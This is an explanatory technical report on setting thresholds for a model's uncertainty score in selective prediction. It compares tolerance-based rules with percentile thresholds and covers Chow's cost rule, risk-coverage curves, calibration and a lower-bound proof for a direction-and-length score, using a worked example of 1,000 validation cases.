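# Choosing a threshold on a model's uncertainty score: stated error tolerances and high quantiles of validation uncertainty

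## What does a threshold on an uncertainty score decide?

A machine-learning model normally returns a prediction for every input, including those it is likely to get wrong. Many models can also report an uncertainty score with each prediction, which is higher for less certain predictions. A threshold on this score determines which predictions users act on (those at or below it) and which they hold back. Researchers call this selective prediction, abstention or the reject option, among other names.

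Selective prediction is older than modern neural networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces some of its theoretical foundations to a 1957 paper by Chow. It is now used in areas ranging from medical diagnosis to AI agents that do office work. For these agents, *READY or Not* (2026) treats the choice between accepting an output and escalating it as selective prediction.

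Choosing the threshold is a separate task from building the model or the score. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes "the central calibration problem" as finding the threshold that lets the model answer as many queries as possible within a limit on risk.

### Where the score comes from

Four kinds of uncertainty score are common. One is based on softmax confidence and comes from classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. The last step of such a network, the softmax, converts its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. The uncertainty score is one minus the largest of these numbers.

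Ensemble spread is an uncertainty score that measures how much predictions differ among several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, five image classifiers each give a probability for every label. The score takes the variance of the five probabilities for each label and adds up these variances.

For numerical predictions, a suitable uncertainty score is predicted variance, the network's estimate of how widely true values spread around its output. Another score is a new input's distance from the training data. Engineers usually measure this distance in the network's internal representation rather than in raw pixels or readings.

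Predicted variance needs a special training rule, because training examples do not come with a true variance attached. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks to minimise the following quantity, where μ is the predicted value, σ² the predicted variance and y the true value:

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

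A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the first term, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error. The same paper then combines several such networks, five by default. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values across networks, so it grows when the networks predict large variances and also when their predicted values differ.

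These four are a rough summary of the many methods in this field. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) identifies five families of method among the ensemble and approximate Bayesian approaches alone.

Different uncertainty scores also reflect different causes of error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity from novelty. An input is ambiguous when the available features do not determine the answer, or when the model has the wrong form to capture it; more training data may not help. An input is novel when it is unlike anything in the training set, for example because a sensor has broken. Softmax confidence mostly reflects ambiguity, because a classifier that has only learned to tell labels apart gives little information about whether an input belongs to any of them. Distance from the training data reflects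 novelty.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91% even though the noise contained no digits.

Softmax confidence can mislead when read as a probability, but it works much better for ranking predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%. Yet a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 93% of the time.

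Hendrickx and colleagues point out that when engineers choose a threshold from past data, the score often only needs to rank predictions well. But the threshold should be used only with the score it was chosen for. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares three methods and notes that their scores can cover different ranges on the same data and task, so a cut-off of 0.2 on one score may have no particular meaning on another.

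A score may also rank cases poorly. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested a range of scores on a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments that a molecule leaves in a measuring instrument. They rated each score from 0, where it sets aside all the wrong answers first, to 1, where it does no better than withholding cases at random. When the model had to name the exact molecule, its plain confidence was rated 0.37 and the distance to the nearest training examples 0.99. Moving the threshold on that distance would change how many cases the laboratory sets aside but barely change the accuracy of the rest.

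### Accept, withhold, escalate

Write u for the uncertainty score and τ for the threshold. The rule is

$$\text{accept if } u \le \tau, \qquad \text{withhold if } u > \tau.$$

Many papers work with a confidence score instead, higher when the model is surer, and the inequality then runs the other way.

Withholding a prediction means not using it. Escalating means doing something further with the case, and Rabanser lists the usual options: sending it to a human expert, sending it to a more powerful model, or collecting more data. A withheld prediction can still be kept, as in the mass-spectra work by Jürgens and colleagues, where it remains a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can look at separately.

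How well a threshold works depends on what counts as an error. In classification, an error is a wrong label. In numerical prediction, almost every answer has some error, so the user has to set an error limit, L, the largest error the task can tolerate in a single prediction. If a part must fit to within 0.1 mm, L is 0.1 mm, so a prediction of its length can be off by 0.05 mm but not by 0.3 mm. Below, "unacceptable error" means a wrong label or an error larger than L.

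A handful of counts then describe the result. Coverage is the share of all cases that the rule accepts, and the withholding rate is the remainder. The accepted-error rate is the share of accepted predictions that are unacceptable errors; papers call it selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes both in terms of C correct answers and E wrong answers that a model gives to N questions:

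$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

If the model answers nothing, coverage is zero and the accepted-error rate is undefined, since there is nothing to divide by.

The E errors that fall below the threshold are missed errors. Errors above the threshold are caught, meaning nobody acts on them unchecked. The accepted-error rate is missed errors divided by accepted cases, and it is the rate that matters to someone who receives only accepted predictions. Dividing caught errors by all errors gives the share of the model's errors that the threshold catches, which can be low even when the accepted-error rate is acceptably low.

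Lowering τ reduces coverage. It also reduces the accepted-error rate, provided the score tends to be higher for errors than for correct predictions. Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots the accepted-error rate against coverage.

### The data behind a threshold

Engineers divide their labelled cases into three parts. The model learns from the training data. The validation data, which the model has not learned from, serve to set the threshold. The test data stay aside until the end, to check how the finished combination of model and threshold performs. (The literature on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for attaching guarantees to predictions, calls the validation set the calibration set.)

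Setting the threshold on training data would be a mistake, because a model usually makes fewer errors on examples it has already fitted and often gives them lower uncertainty scores. Reusing the validation data for the final check is a milder version of the same mistake, because the threshold already suits those cases. The test data must also contain the kinds of cases the threshold is meant to reject. Hendrickx and colleagues note, for example, that a test set for a system meant to reject novel inputs has to include novel inputs.

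Applying validation results to future cases relies on an assumption called exchangeability. Validation and future cases are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Loosely, this means that only chance determines which group a case ends up in. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than requiring cases to be independent and identically distributed, but it still fails easily, for example when the validation cases come from one hospital and the future cases from another.

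Jürgens and colleagues split 231,104 mass spectra into 194,119 for training, 19,429 for validation and 17,556 for testing. The benchmark keeps the molecules in each part structurally different from those in the others, so that a model cannot score well by recognising near-copies of molecules it has seen. Training and test cases are therefore deliberately not exchangeable.

The researchers split the test set itself into two equal halves, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. Both halves come from the same pool of molecules, so exchangeability between them is a much more reasonable assumption. A laboratory that applied the threshold to spectra from a different instrument would have to justify that assumption again.

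### A thousand validation cases

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A model has made 1,000 predictions on validation data, where the true answers are known, and each prediction has a different uncertainty score. 44 of the predictions are unacceptable errors. The table sorts the predictions from the lowest score to the highest and groups them into bands. The last four columns show the result of placing the threshold at the top of each band, so that the rule accepts that band and everything below it.

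| Band of cases, by score | Errors in the band | Cases accepted | Errors missed | Errors caught | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest 500 | 2 | 500 | 2 | 42 | 0.4% |
| Next 300 | 6 | 800 | 8 | 36 | 1.0% |
| Next 100 | 8 | 900 | 16 | 28 | 1.8% |
| Next 50 | 9 | 950 | 25 | 19 | 2.6% |
| Next 40 | 13 | 990 | 38 | 6 | 3.8% |
| Top 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 44 | 0 | 4.4% |

The score in this example separates errors from correct predictions fairly well. Six of the ten highest-scoring predictions are wrong, compared with two of the lowest 500. With a perfect score, all 44 errors would be at the top, and withholding 44 predictions would remove them all. With this score, withholding half the predictions still leaves two errors.

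### Two ways to choose

A user can choose a threshold from the right-hand column of the table by first deciding how much error is tolerable. Someone who tolerates an error rate of 2% among accepted cases can accept the 900 cases with the lowest uncertainty, where the rate is 1.8%, but not the lowest 950, where it is 2.6%. The other 100 cases are withheld. The rate on new cases will differ somewhat from the 1.8% observed on these 1,000, so a careful user leaves a margin. Such a threshold is tolerance-based, meaning that it follows from a statement about errors, whether a limit on a single error, a target rate, or a comparison of the costs of errors and reviews.

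The other way to choose a threshold is by how unusual a score is, regardless of the model's errors. The user sets a quantile threshold at a high percentile of the validation scores, commonly the 95th or 99th. About 95% of the validation cases score at or below the 95th percentile. Finding it requires only the scores, not labels.

Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between rejectors that optimise a stated criterion, such as cost or a maximum error rate, and rejectors that reject a fixed fraction of cases. They add that this fraction has to come from domain knowledge, a plot of accuracy against rejection rate, or a default. A short passage in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives both rules, as an explicit tolerance or a 95% or 99% quantile.

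In the example, a threshold at the 95th percentile withholds the 50 highest-scoring cases, which include 19 of the 44 errors, and lets the other 25 errors through. The remaining 31 withheld predictions were correct, and if the user escalates them, a reviewer spends time confirming them. Withholding 50 cases at random would catch only about two errors on average. At the 99th percentile, the rule withholds ten cases and catches six errors, so a larger share of the withheld cases are errors, but it lets 38 errors through.

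In this example, a threshold at the 95th percentile stops 43% of the errors, and one at the 99th stops 14%. The percentile is neither the share of errors caught nor the share of accepted predictions that are right. At the 95th percentile, 97.4% of accepted predictions are right, but 95.6% of predictions were already right without a threshold, so most of that accuracy comes from the model.

The same percentile gives a very different result with a weaker model. The main ensemble that Jürgens and colleagues tested ranked the correct molecule first for about 13% of spectra. If a laboratory withheld the 5% of its answers with the highest uncertainty, and all of them were wrong, which is the best possible result for the score, about 86% of the answers it accepted would still name the wrong molecule.

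## What can be held fixed: an error limit, an error rate, a cost or a share of cases?

The instruction "We can tolerate 2% error" is incomplete. The 2% may refer to errors among accepted predictions or among all cases. The speaker may instead care about how many of the model's errors the threshold catches, or how much a missed error costs compared with a review. These readings can lead to different thresholds.

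An error limit, L, determines which predictions count as unacceptable errors, but not how many of them the user can tolerate. Tolerating none is rarely workable. In the example of 1,000 cases, even the 500 with the lowest scores include two errors. A user who has set L therefore usually needs a second number.

That number may be a limit on the accepted-error rate. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, contrast this rate with generalized risk, which divides the same missed errors by all cases, including withheld ones. If the user in the example accepts 950 cases, the 25 missed errors are 2.6% of the accepted cases and 2.5% of all cases. This threshold therefore meets a 2.5% limit on generalized risk but exceeds the same limit on the accepted-error rate. The difference between the two measures grows as coverage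 falls.

The accepted-error rate matters to someone who receives an accepted prediction, while the rate among all cases describes the whole system before anyone knows which cases it will accept. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Lowering the threshold never adds missed errors, so it cannot raise the rate among all cases, but it can raise the accepted-error rate if the score is bad enough. For instance, withholding 50 correct predictions from the example would leave 44 errors among 950 cases, or 4.6% instead of 4.4%.

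A hospital could also set a minimum share of errors to catch. To catch 90% of the model's 44 errors, it can miss at most four, which puts the threshold somewhere between the 500th and the 800th case. The number of errors it can miss grows with the number the model makes, so a model with 400 errors could meet the same requirement and still let 40 through.

A user can also state how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid one missed error. The acceptable number of errors then follows from that ratio.

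The table shows these quantities for the example. Its last column gives the error rate among cases just below the threshold, which determines the trade-off between avoiding errors and accepting more cases.

| Cases accepted | Missed errors, share of accepted cases | Missed errors, share of all cases | Share of errors caught | Error rate in the last band accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.4% |
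| 800 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 82% | 2% |
| 900 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 64% | 8% |
| 950 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 43% | 18% |
| 990 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 14% | 32.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0% | 60% |

### Chow's rule

The rule for a user who knows the cost is the oldest result in the field. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit it to a 1970 paper by Chow, while Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, trace it to his 1957 paper.

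Write r(x) for the conditional risk, which is the average loss to expect from accepting the model's prediction for an input x. If all errors are equally bad and each counts as a loss of 1, r(x) is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Let ε be the cost of withholding a case, on the same scale. The expected cost of a batch of cases is then

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} r(x) \; + \sum_{\text{withheld}} \varepsilon$$

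Each case adds either r(x) or ε to this total, and the choice made for one case does not affect any other. The total is therefore lowest when every case adds the smaller of the two:

$$\text{accept if } r(x) < \varepsilon, \qquad \text{withhold if } r(x) > \varepsilon.$$

When r(x) equals ε, both choices cost the same.

Suppose that a missed error costs £500 and a review £50, so that ε is 0.1. The rule accepts cases with less than a 10% chance of error. In the example these are the lowest 900, because the last band accepted has an error rate of 8% and the next one 18%. The 16 missed errors cost £8,000 and the 100 reviews £5,000, for a total of £13,000. Accepting 800 cases would cost £14,000, and accepting 950 would cost £15,000. (This assumes that a review always finds the error and always costs the same.)

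The rule also works when some errors are worse than others, but r(x) is then the expected loss rather than the probability of error. In a screening test, for example, a missed tumour might count as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. Predicting "healthy" for a patient with a 3% chance of a tumour then has an expected loss of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, while predicting "tumour" for a patient with an 80% chance has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The "healthy" prediction is therefore riskier to accept, even though it has a 97% chance of being right and the "tumour" prediction has an 80% chance.

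Finding ε is difficult. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, explains that costs are hard to estimate, differ between classes, and can change after the model has been trained. In Guan's example, the diagnosis of cancerous tissue, a misdiagnosis and a missed diagnosis both cause suffering, but usually in unequal and unknown amounts. Franc and colleagues add that errors and reviews may not be measurable in the same unit, as when errors harm patients and reviews take up staff time.

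Guan's own method starts without the costs. The user limits the share of each class that may be withheld, and an algorithm searches for pairs of cut-offs that give the best available combinations of false positives and false negatives. The user then picks one of these combinations, using the costs if they are known by then.

### Three problems with the same form of answer

Two simpler methods avoid stating a cost, and Franc and colleagues trace both to work by Pietraszek in 2005. The first sets a target error rate α for accepted cases and accepts as many cases as possible without exceeding it. The second sets a minimum coverage ω and makes the error rate on accepted cases as low as possible. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) give typical values of at least 95% accuracy on accepted cases for the first method, or acceptance of at least 90%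 of cases for the second.

Franc and colleagues proved that the three problems have solutions of the same form. The optimal rule accepts a prediction when r(x) is below some cut-off and withholds it when r(x) is above. Only the position of the cut-off differs:

| What the user fixes | What the rule optimises | Cut-off on r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of withholding, ε | Lowest expected total cost | ε |
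| Target rate, α | Highest coverage | α + b, where b is zero or more |
| Minimum coverage, ω | Lowest accepted-error rate | β, set so that a share ω of cases falls below it |

In all three problems, the best classifier always picks the label with the lowest expected loss. But the rule has the same form for any fixed classifier, which matters because most users have a trained model they cannot change.

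A cut-off on risk is optimal because any other rule can be improved by swapping cases. If a rule accepts a case with a 10% risk of error and withholds one with a 5% risk, swapping the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors. The original rule was therefore not the best for that coverage. It was not the best for a target error rate either, because fewer expected errors leave room to accept more cases. An optimal rule therefore accepts cases from the lowest risk up to some cut-off. Shekhar and colleagues use a similar argument by contradiction for two-class problems with a limit on the share of cases withheld.

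The cut-off for a target rate α is at least as high as α. If a user accepts only cases with a risk below α, the average risk of those cases is also below α. The user can therefore accept some cases with a risk above α as well, until the average reaches α. The extra amount b is how far above α an accepted case's risk can be.

With a target error rate of 1%, the 500 cases with the lowest uncertainty in the example could contain five errors, but they contain only two. The next 300 cases have an error rate of 2%, so they contain six errors where the target allows three. Together, the 800 cases contain eight errors, an average rate of exactly 1.0%, so the user accepts them all, including 300 from a band with twice the target rate.

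This matters to the people whom those 300 cases concern. If no accepted case should have a risk above 1%, the cut-off has to be 1%. The user can then accept only the 500 lowest-risk cases, whose average error rate is 0.4%.

When cases tie at the cut-off, the optimal rule may accept only some of them. Suppose the target is 2%, and all 50 cases in the band with an 18% error rate have the same risk. The 900 cases with the lowest risk contain 16 errors, two fewer than the target allows. Accepting the whole band would add nine errors, eight more than the target allows for 50 cases. The optimal rule therefore accepts each of these 50 cases with a probability of two in eight, or 25%. When risk varies continuously, ties practically never occur and this step is unnecessary.

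The equivalence holds for the best rule when the true risks are known. In practice, the three problems need different data. With a fixed cost, the cut-off is known in advance, but applying it requires an estimate of r(x) that is accurate as a probability. A target error rate requires labelled validation cases. For a fixed coverage, unlabelled cases are enough once there is a score to rank them, and Shekhar and colleagues set their cut-off this way.

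### From a percentile to an error rate and back

The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted cases for each percentile threshold. In the example, the 95th percentile gives an error rate of 2.6%. To choose a percentile from a target error rate, the user finds the highest coverage at which the curve is at or below the target. A target of 2% gives the 90th percentile, and a target of 1% gives the 80th.

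Converting a percentile into an error rate requires labels, which setting the percentile does not, and the result holds only for one model, one score and one population of cases. The error rate is also unreliable when it is estimated from few cases, since a single error among the first ten accepted predictions makes it 10%.

The curve also contains the risk of the cases right at the threshold, which is what a comparison with a price requires. Write R(c) for the accepted-error rate at coverage c. The missed errors, as a share of all cases, are then c × R(c). Raising the coverage slightly adds the cases at the threshold, so their risk is the rate at which this product grows:

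$$r_{\text{threshold}} = \frac{d}{dc}\big[c\,R(c)\big] = R(c) + c\,R'(c)$$

The term R(c) is the average risk of the accepted cases. The term c R′(c) is positive wherever the curve rises, and it equals the amount b from the theorem when R(c) equals the target rate. With real data, the user takes differences between nearby points. In the example, going from 900 to 950 accepted cases raises coverage by five percentage points and raises missed errors from 1.6% to 2.5% of all cases. The error rate in that band is therefore 0.9 / 5 = 18%.

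### The price hidden in a percentile

The solutions to the three problems have the same form, so a user who fixes a percentile also fixes a cost of withholding, usually without knowing it. In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, Franc and Prusa (2019) worked out the relation for a target rate, where the cut-off α + b corresponds to the cost of withholding, ε. The same reasoning applies to the cut-off for a fixed coverage.

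A threshold at the 95th percentile in the example accepts a band with an 18% error rate and withholds the next band, with 32.5%. By Chow's rule, this is the right place to stop only if a review costs between 0.18 and 0.325 of a missed error. So the user is acting as if one missed error were worth between about three and six reviews. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Riskiest band accepted | Next band, withheld | Implied value of a missed error |
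|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80th percentile (1% target) | 2% | 8% | 12.5 to 50 reviews |
| 90th percentile (2% target) | 8% | 18% | 5.6 to 12.5 reviews |
| 95th percentile | 18% | 32.5% | 3.1 to 5.6 reviews |
| 99th percentile | 32.5% | 60% | 1.7 to 3.1 reviews |

Treating a missed error as equivalent to three reviews may be about right for tasks where a mistake only means that somebody has to redo a small piece of work. If a missed error is instead as bad as 20 reviews, the threshold at the 95th percentile gives a total equivalent to 550 reviews per 1,000 cases: 500 for the 25 missed errors and 50 for the reviews themselves. Accepting only 800 cases would reduce the total to 360.

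The average error rate can hide this. An accepted-error rate of 2.6% at the 95th percentile may look tolerable, but nearly one in five of the last 50 cases accepted is wrong, and for many users those cases would be well worth checking.

The implied trade-off between missed errors and reviews also changes when the model does. If retraining halved the number of errors in every band, a threshold at the 95th percentile would accept a band with a 9% error rate and withhold one with about 16%. This would imply that one missed error is as bad as roughly six to eleven reviews, even though nobody had reconsidered how serious errors are.

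Kashani Motlagh and colleagues require the accuracy of the withheld predictions to be no better than chance, allowing for random variation, because they object to withholding many more correct predictions than wrong ones. Their method sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, but the same test can be applied to all the example's predictions together. At the 95th percentile, 31 of the 50 withheld predictions are correct. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give more than 31 heads only about 3% of the time, so this threshold fails the test at the 5% level. The 99th percentile passes, since only four of the ten withheld predictions are correct.

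This test is attractive because the user doesn't have to state a cost or a target, but it still assumes a cost. Withholding only groups of predictions that are wrong about half the time makes sense if a missed error costs about as much as two reviews. It is much too lenient for the user whose errors cost as much as 20 reviews.

### The score has to rank cases by risk

All of this treats a threshold on the uncertainty score as if it were a cut-off on r(x). That is legitimate under one condition, which Franc and colleagues build into their definition of a proper uncertainty score: it has to put cases in the same order as their conditional risk. For any two inputs x and x′,

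$$r(x) < r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; u(x) < u(x').$$

Even ensemble spread in arbitrary units will do, provided that a larger spread always goes with a larger risk.

Common scores can fail this condition even when the model's probabilities are perfect. In the screening example, one minus the largest probability is 0.03 for the "healthy" prediction and 0.2 for the "tumour" prediction, while their expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold on softmax confidence would withhold the "tumour" prediction first, even though its expected loss is lower.

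If an uncertainty score ranks cases poorly by risk, a threshold on it can still meet a target error rate, but it has to withhold more cases than a better score would. It is also harder to tell how many withheld cases are being traded for each error avoided, because the cases near the threshold are a mixture of safe and risky ones, and their average error rate doesn't describe either group.

One remedy is to train the score to order cases by conditional risk. Franc and Prusa wrote a training objective that is lowest when the score does this, and tested it on ten classification problems. The learned scores gave better results than the usual ones, which are the estimated probabilities for logistic regression and the distance to the decision boundary for a support vector machine.

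### How far real scores fall short

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the shortfall against an ideal ranking that puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy with nothing withheld, the best possible accuracy on accepted cases at coverage c is

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

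They call the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. In the example, a is 95.6%. At the 95th percentile the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 97.4%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. At the 99th percentile they are 96.6% and 96.2%, a gap of 0.4 points. The smaller gap doesn't mean the score is better, since even a perfect ranking could remove only ten errors at that threshold.

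The ideal is stricter than a proper uncertainty score. A proper score depends on how likely each prediction is to be wrong, whereas the ideal ranking requires knowing which predictions actually are wrong. If 50 cases each have an 18% risk and nothing in the inputs separates them further, no score can pick out the nine errors. Part of the gap is therefore beyond the reach of any score, and Rabanser and Papernot bound the whole by a sum of five terms:

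| Source of the gap | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the answer | Repeated or cleaner labels, in part |
| Approximation error | The model is too simple for the task | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | The score puts cases in the wrong order | Ensembles, or a separate network that predicts errors |
| Statistical noise | The validation or test set is small | More data; four times as much halves this term |
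| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or the cases in use differ from the training data | Better training, adaptation to the new cases |

The sum is an upper limit, so the terms can add up to more than the measured gap. They also interact, because a larger model often ranks better too. The table is most useful as a list of things to check.

Researchers usually summarize a score's performance in one number by measuring an area. Franc and colleagues point out that the area under the risk-coverage curve is the expected error rate on accepted cases if someone picks the coverage at random. The area of the gap, called the excess area, is the average shortfall in accuracy over all levels of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot measured it for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The version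 with 4 billion parameters answered 59.6% of the questions correctly and had an excess area of 0.107, an average shortfall of about 11 percentage points. The version with 12 billion parameters answered 74.5% correctly and had an excess area of 0.082.

They then split the questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute this contrast to Bayes noise, which probably does account for much of it. But the model presumably also gets more of the noisy questions wrong. Traub and colleagues warn that the excess area still depends on a model's accuracy, so it does not isolate the quality of the model's ranking.

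Traub and colleagues also object that areas under the usual curve give too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Such an error counts at every level of coverage, including the lowest, where it is one of very few accepted cases. With 1,000 cases, an error ranked tenth by confidence adds nearly seven times as much to the area as one ranked 500th. If the curve instead shows missed errors as a share of all cases, the ratio is about two. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and this change of measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five. A user who needs one threshold can avoid the dispute by comparing scores near the coverage they intend to use.

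Calibration, a common attempt at improvement, adjusts confidence values so that, for instance, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot show why this does little to narrow the gap. If an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the same cases are accepted at every level of coverage, so the errors are the same too. Binning can even do harm, because it gives many cases the same value, which makes the choice among them random.

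Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. It can change how inputs rank by confidence, but rarely does. In a constructed example by Rabanser and Papernot, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, and dividing the raw outputs by three changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. They note that Cattelan and Silva, among others, found that such scaling improved ranking slightly (*How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, 2023).

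Rabanser and Papernot also tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. They found the same pattern for Gemma 3, using an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the model.

Calibration still matters to a user who applies Chow's rule directly. It affects where on the risk-coverage curve the user ends up, though it does not improve the curve itself. If ε is 0.1 and an overconfident model assigns a 5% risk to cases that are wrong 18% of the time, the rule will accept them. A user who sets the threshold from labelled validation data avoids this problem by using observed error rates instead of the model's estimates.

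Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether a score can be improved. They use held-out data to train a small second network to predict the model's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain information about risk that the score lacks. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost nothing over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a good deal over plain and temperature-scaled confidence but hardly anything over an ensemble. On a data set of similar-looking car models, only one of the four methods tested, the ensemble, left little to gain.

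## When can the score be compared directly with the error limit?

The simplest tolerance-based rule is to withhold a prediction when its score u exceeds the error limit L. If a predicted part length may be off by at most 0.1 mm, the user withholds every prediction with a score above 0.1 mm. The user doesn't have to collect validation data or pick a percentile.

The score can be compared directly with the error limit only if it has the same units as the error and there is a proof that connects the two. Softmax confidence has no units, so it does not meet the first condition. Ensemble spread and predicted standard deviation are in millimetres when the prediction is, but neither is an upper bound on the error. Five networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong length. And if errors follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them are larger than the standard deviation, even when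 the network predicts that standard deviation perfectly. A prediction whose standard deviation is just below the error limit would then have nearly a one in three chance of an error above the limit.

A proof can show that a prediction is unacceptable by giving a lower bound on its error, or that it is acceptable by giving an upper bound. The rule "withhold when u exceeds L" has so far come with a lower bound.

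### A score made from a length and a direction

Choi and colleagues propose this rule for their own score, Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping. It applies to predictions that consist of several numbers, such as the dimensions of a hole etched in silicon. Such a prediction is a vector, and any nonzero vector is a length R times a direction d, where d has length one. The vector (3, 4), for example, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8).

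The network predicts the two parts separately, as R̂ and d̂, and multiplies them to get its prediction ŷ. True directions always have length one, but the predicted direction can be shorter or longer. The score measures by how much:

$$u = \hat R \,\big|\,\lVert \hat d\rVert - 1\,\big|$$

Since the final prediction ŷ has length R̂‖d̂‖, the score is also the difference between two estimates of the same length, ‖ŷ‖ and the network's separate prediction R̂. The score is therefore in the units of the target.

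A network trained on squared error predicts an average, so its predicted direction vector tends to be shorter when the true direction is uncertain. If the true direction is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best single prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71. Choi and colleagues saw this in a toy problem with two classes, where the cases with high uncertainty scores lay near the class boundary.

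### What the lower bound proves

The proof splits the error into a part that comes from the direction and a part that comes from the length:

$$\hat y - y = \hat R\,(\hat d - d) + (\hat R - R)\,d$$

The second part has length |R̂ − R|, because d has length one. At worst the two parts point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the error is at least the difference between their lengths:

$$\lVert \hat y - y\rVert \;\ge\; \hat R\,\lVert \hat d - d\rVert - |\hat R - R|$$

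The distance between two vectors is also at least the difference between their lengths. Applied to d̂ and d, this means that R̂‖d̂ − d‖ is at least u. Now write ρ for the ratio of the length part to the direction part (Choi and colleagues use ε both for this ratio and for the error limit):

$$\rho = \frac{|\hat R - R|}{\hat R\,\lVert \hat d - d\rVert}, \qquad \lVert \hat y - y\rVert \;\ge\; u\,(1-\rho)$$

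If ρ is close to zero, the error is at least about as large as the score. If ρ is one or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the inequality does not constrain the error.

Suppose that the true value is (10, 0) and L is 1.5. The table shows three predictions.

| R̂ | d̂ | Prediction | u | Actual error | ρ | Result of the rule |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | (0.8, 0) | (8, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | Withheld, correctly |
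| 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | Accepted, a missed error |
| 12.5 | (0.8, 0) | (10, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Withheld, although the prediction is perfect |

The second prediction points in a completely wrong direction, but its direction has length one, so the score is zero. The bound still holds because the error, 14.1, is at least zero. A lower bound can therefore justify withholding a prediction but never accepting one. Even when ρ is zero for every case, the rule only ensures that withheld predictions are unacceptable errors. In the example of 1,000 cases with 44 errors, the rule might use a score with a perfect lower bound and withhold four cases, all errors, but accept the other 40 errors.

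In the third prediction, the length is too large by 2.5 and the direction is too short, but their product is exactly right. Choi and colleagues argue that the length part is usually much smaller than the direction part in trained models, which would make such false alarms rare. But ρ depends on the true values, so nobody can calculate it for a new case.

A user with labelled validation data can at least check how large the length error |R̂ − R| tends to be. Since R̂‖d̂ − d‖ is at least u, the total error is never less than u − |R̂ − R|. If the predicted length is almost never off by more than 0.5, a score above 2.0 is good evidence that the total error exceeds 1.5. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 prevents false alarms but leaves more errors undetected.

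The training settings matter too. Choi and colleagues allow for an extra penalty that pushes the predicted direction towards length one, but they recommend starting without it. On one of six standard data sets, a heavy penalty raised the average validation error from 0.066 to 1.38 because it kept the network from learning the length properly. A poorly learned length also makes the bound uninformative.

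### Which error does the bound refer to?

The bound applies to the length of the whole error vector, but an engineer's limit often applies to each dimension separately. If a model predicts 25 dimensions of a hole and each is off by 0.5 nm, the error vector has a length of 2.5 nm. This prediction meets a limit of 1.5 nm per dimension, even though the vector is longer than 1.5 nm. Only a length above 1.5 × √25 = 7.5 nm guarantees that at least one of the 25 dimensions is off by more than 1.5 nm.

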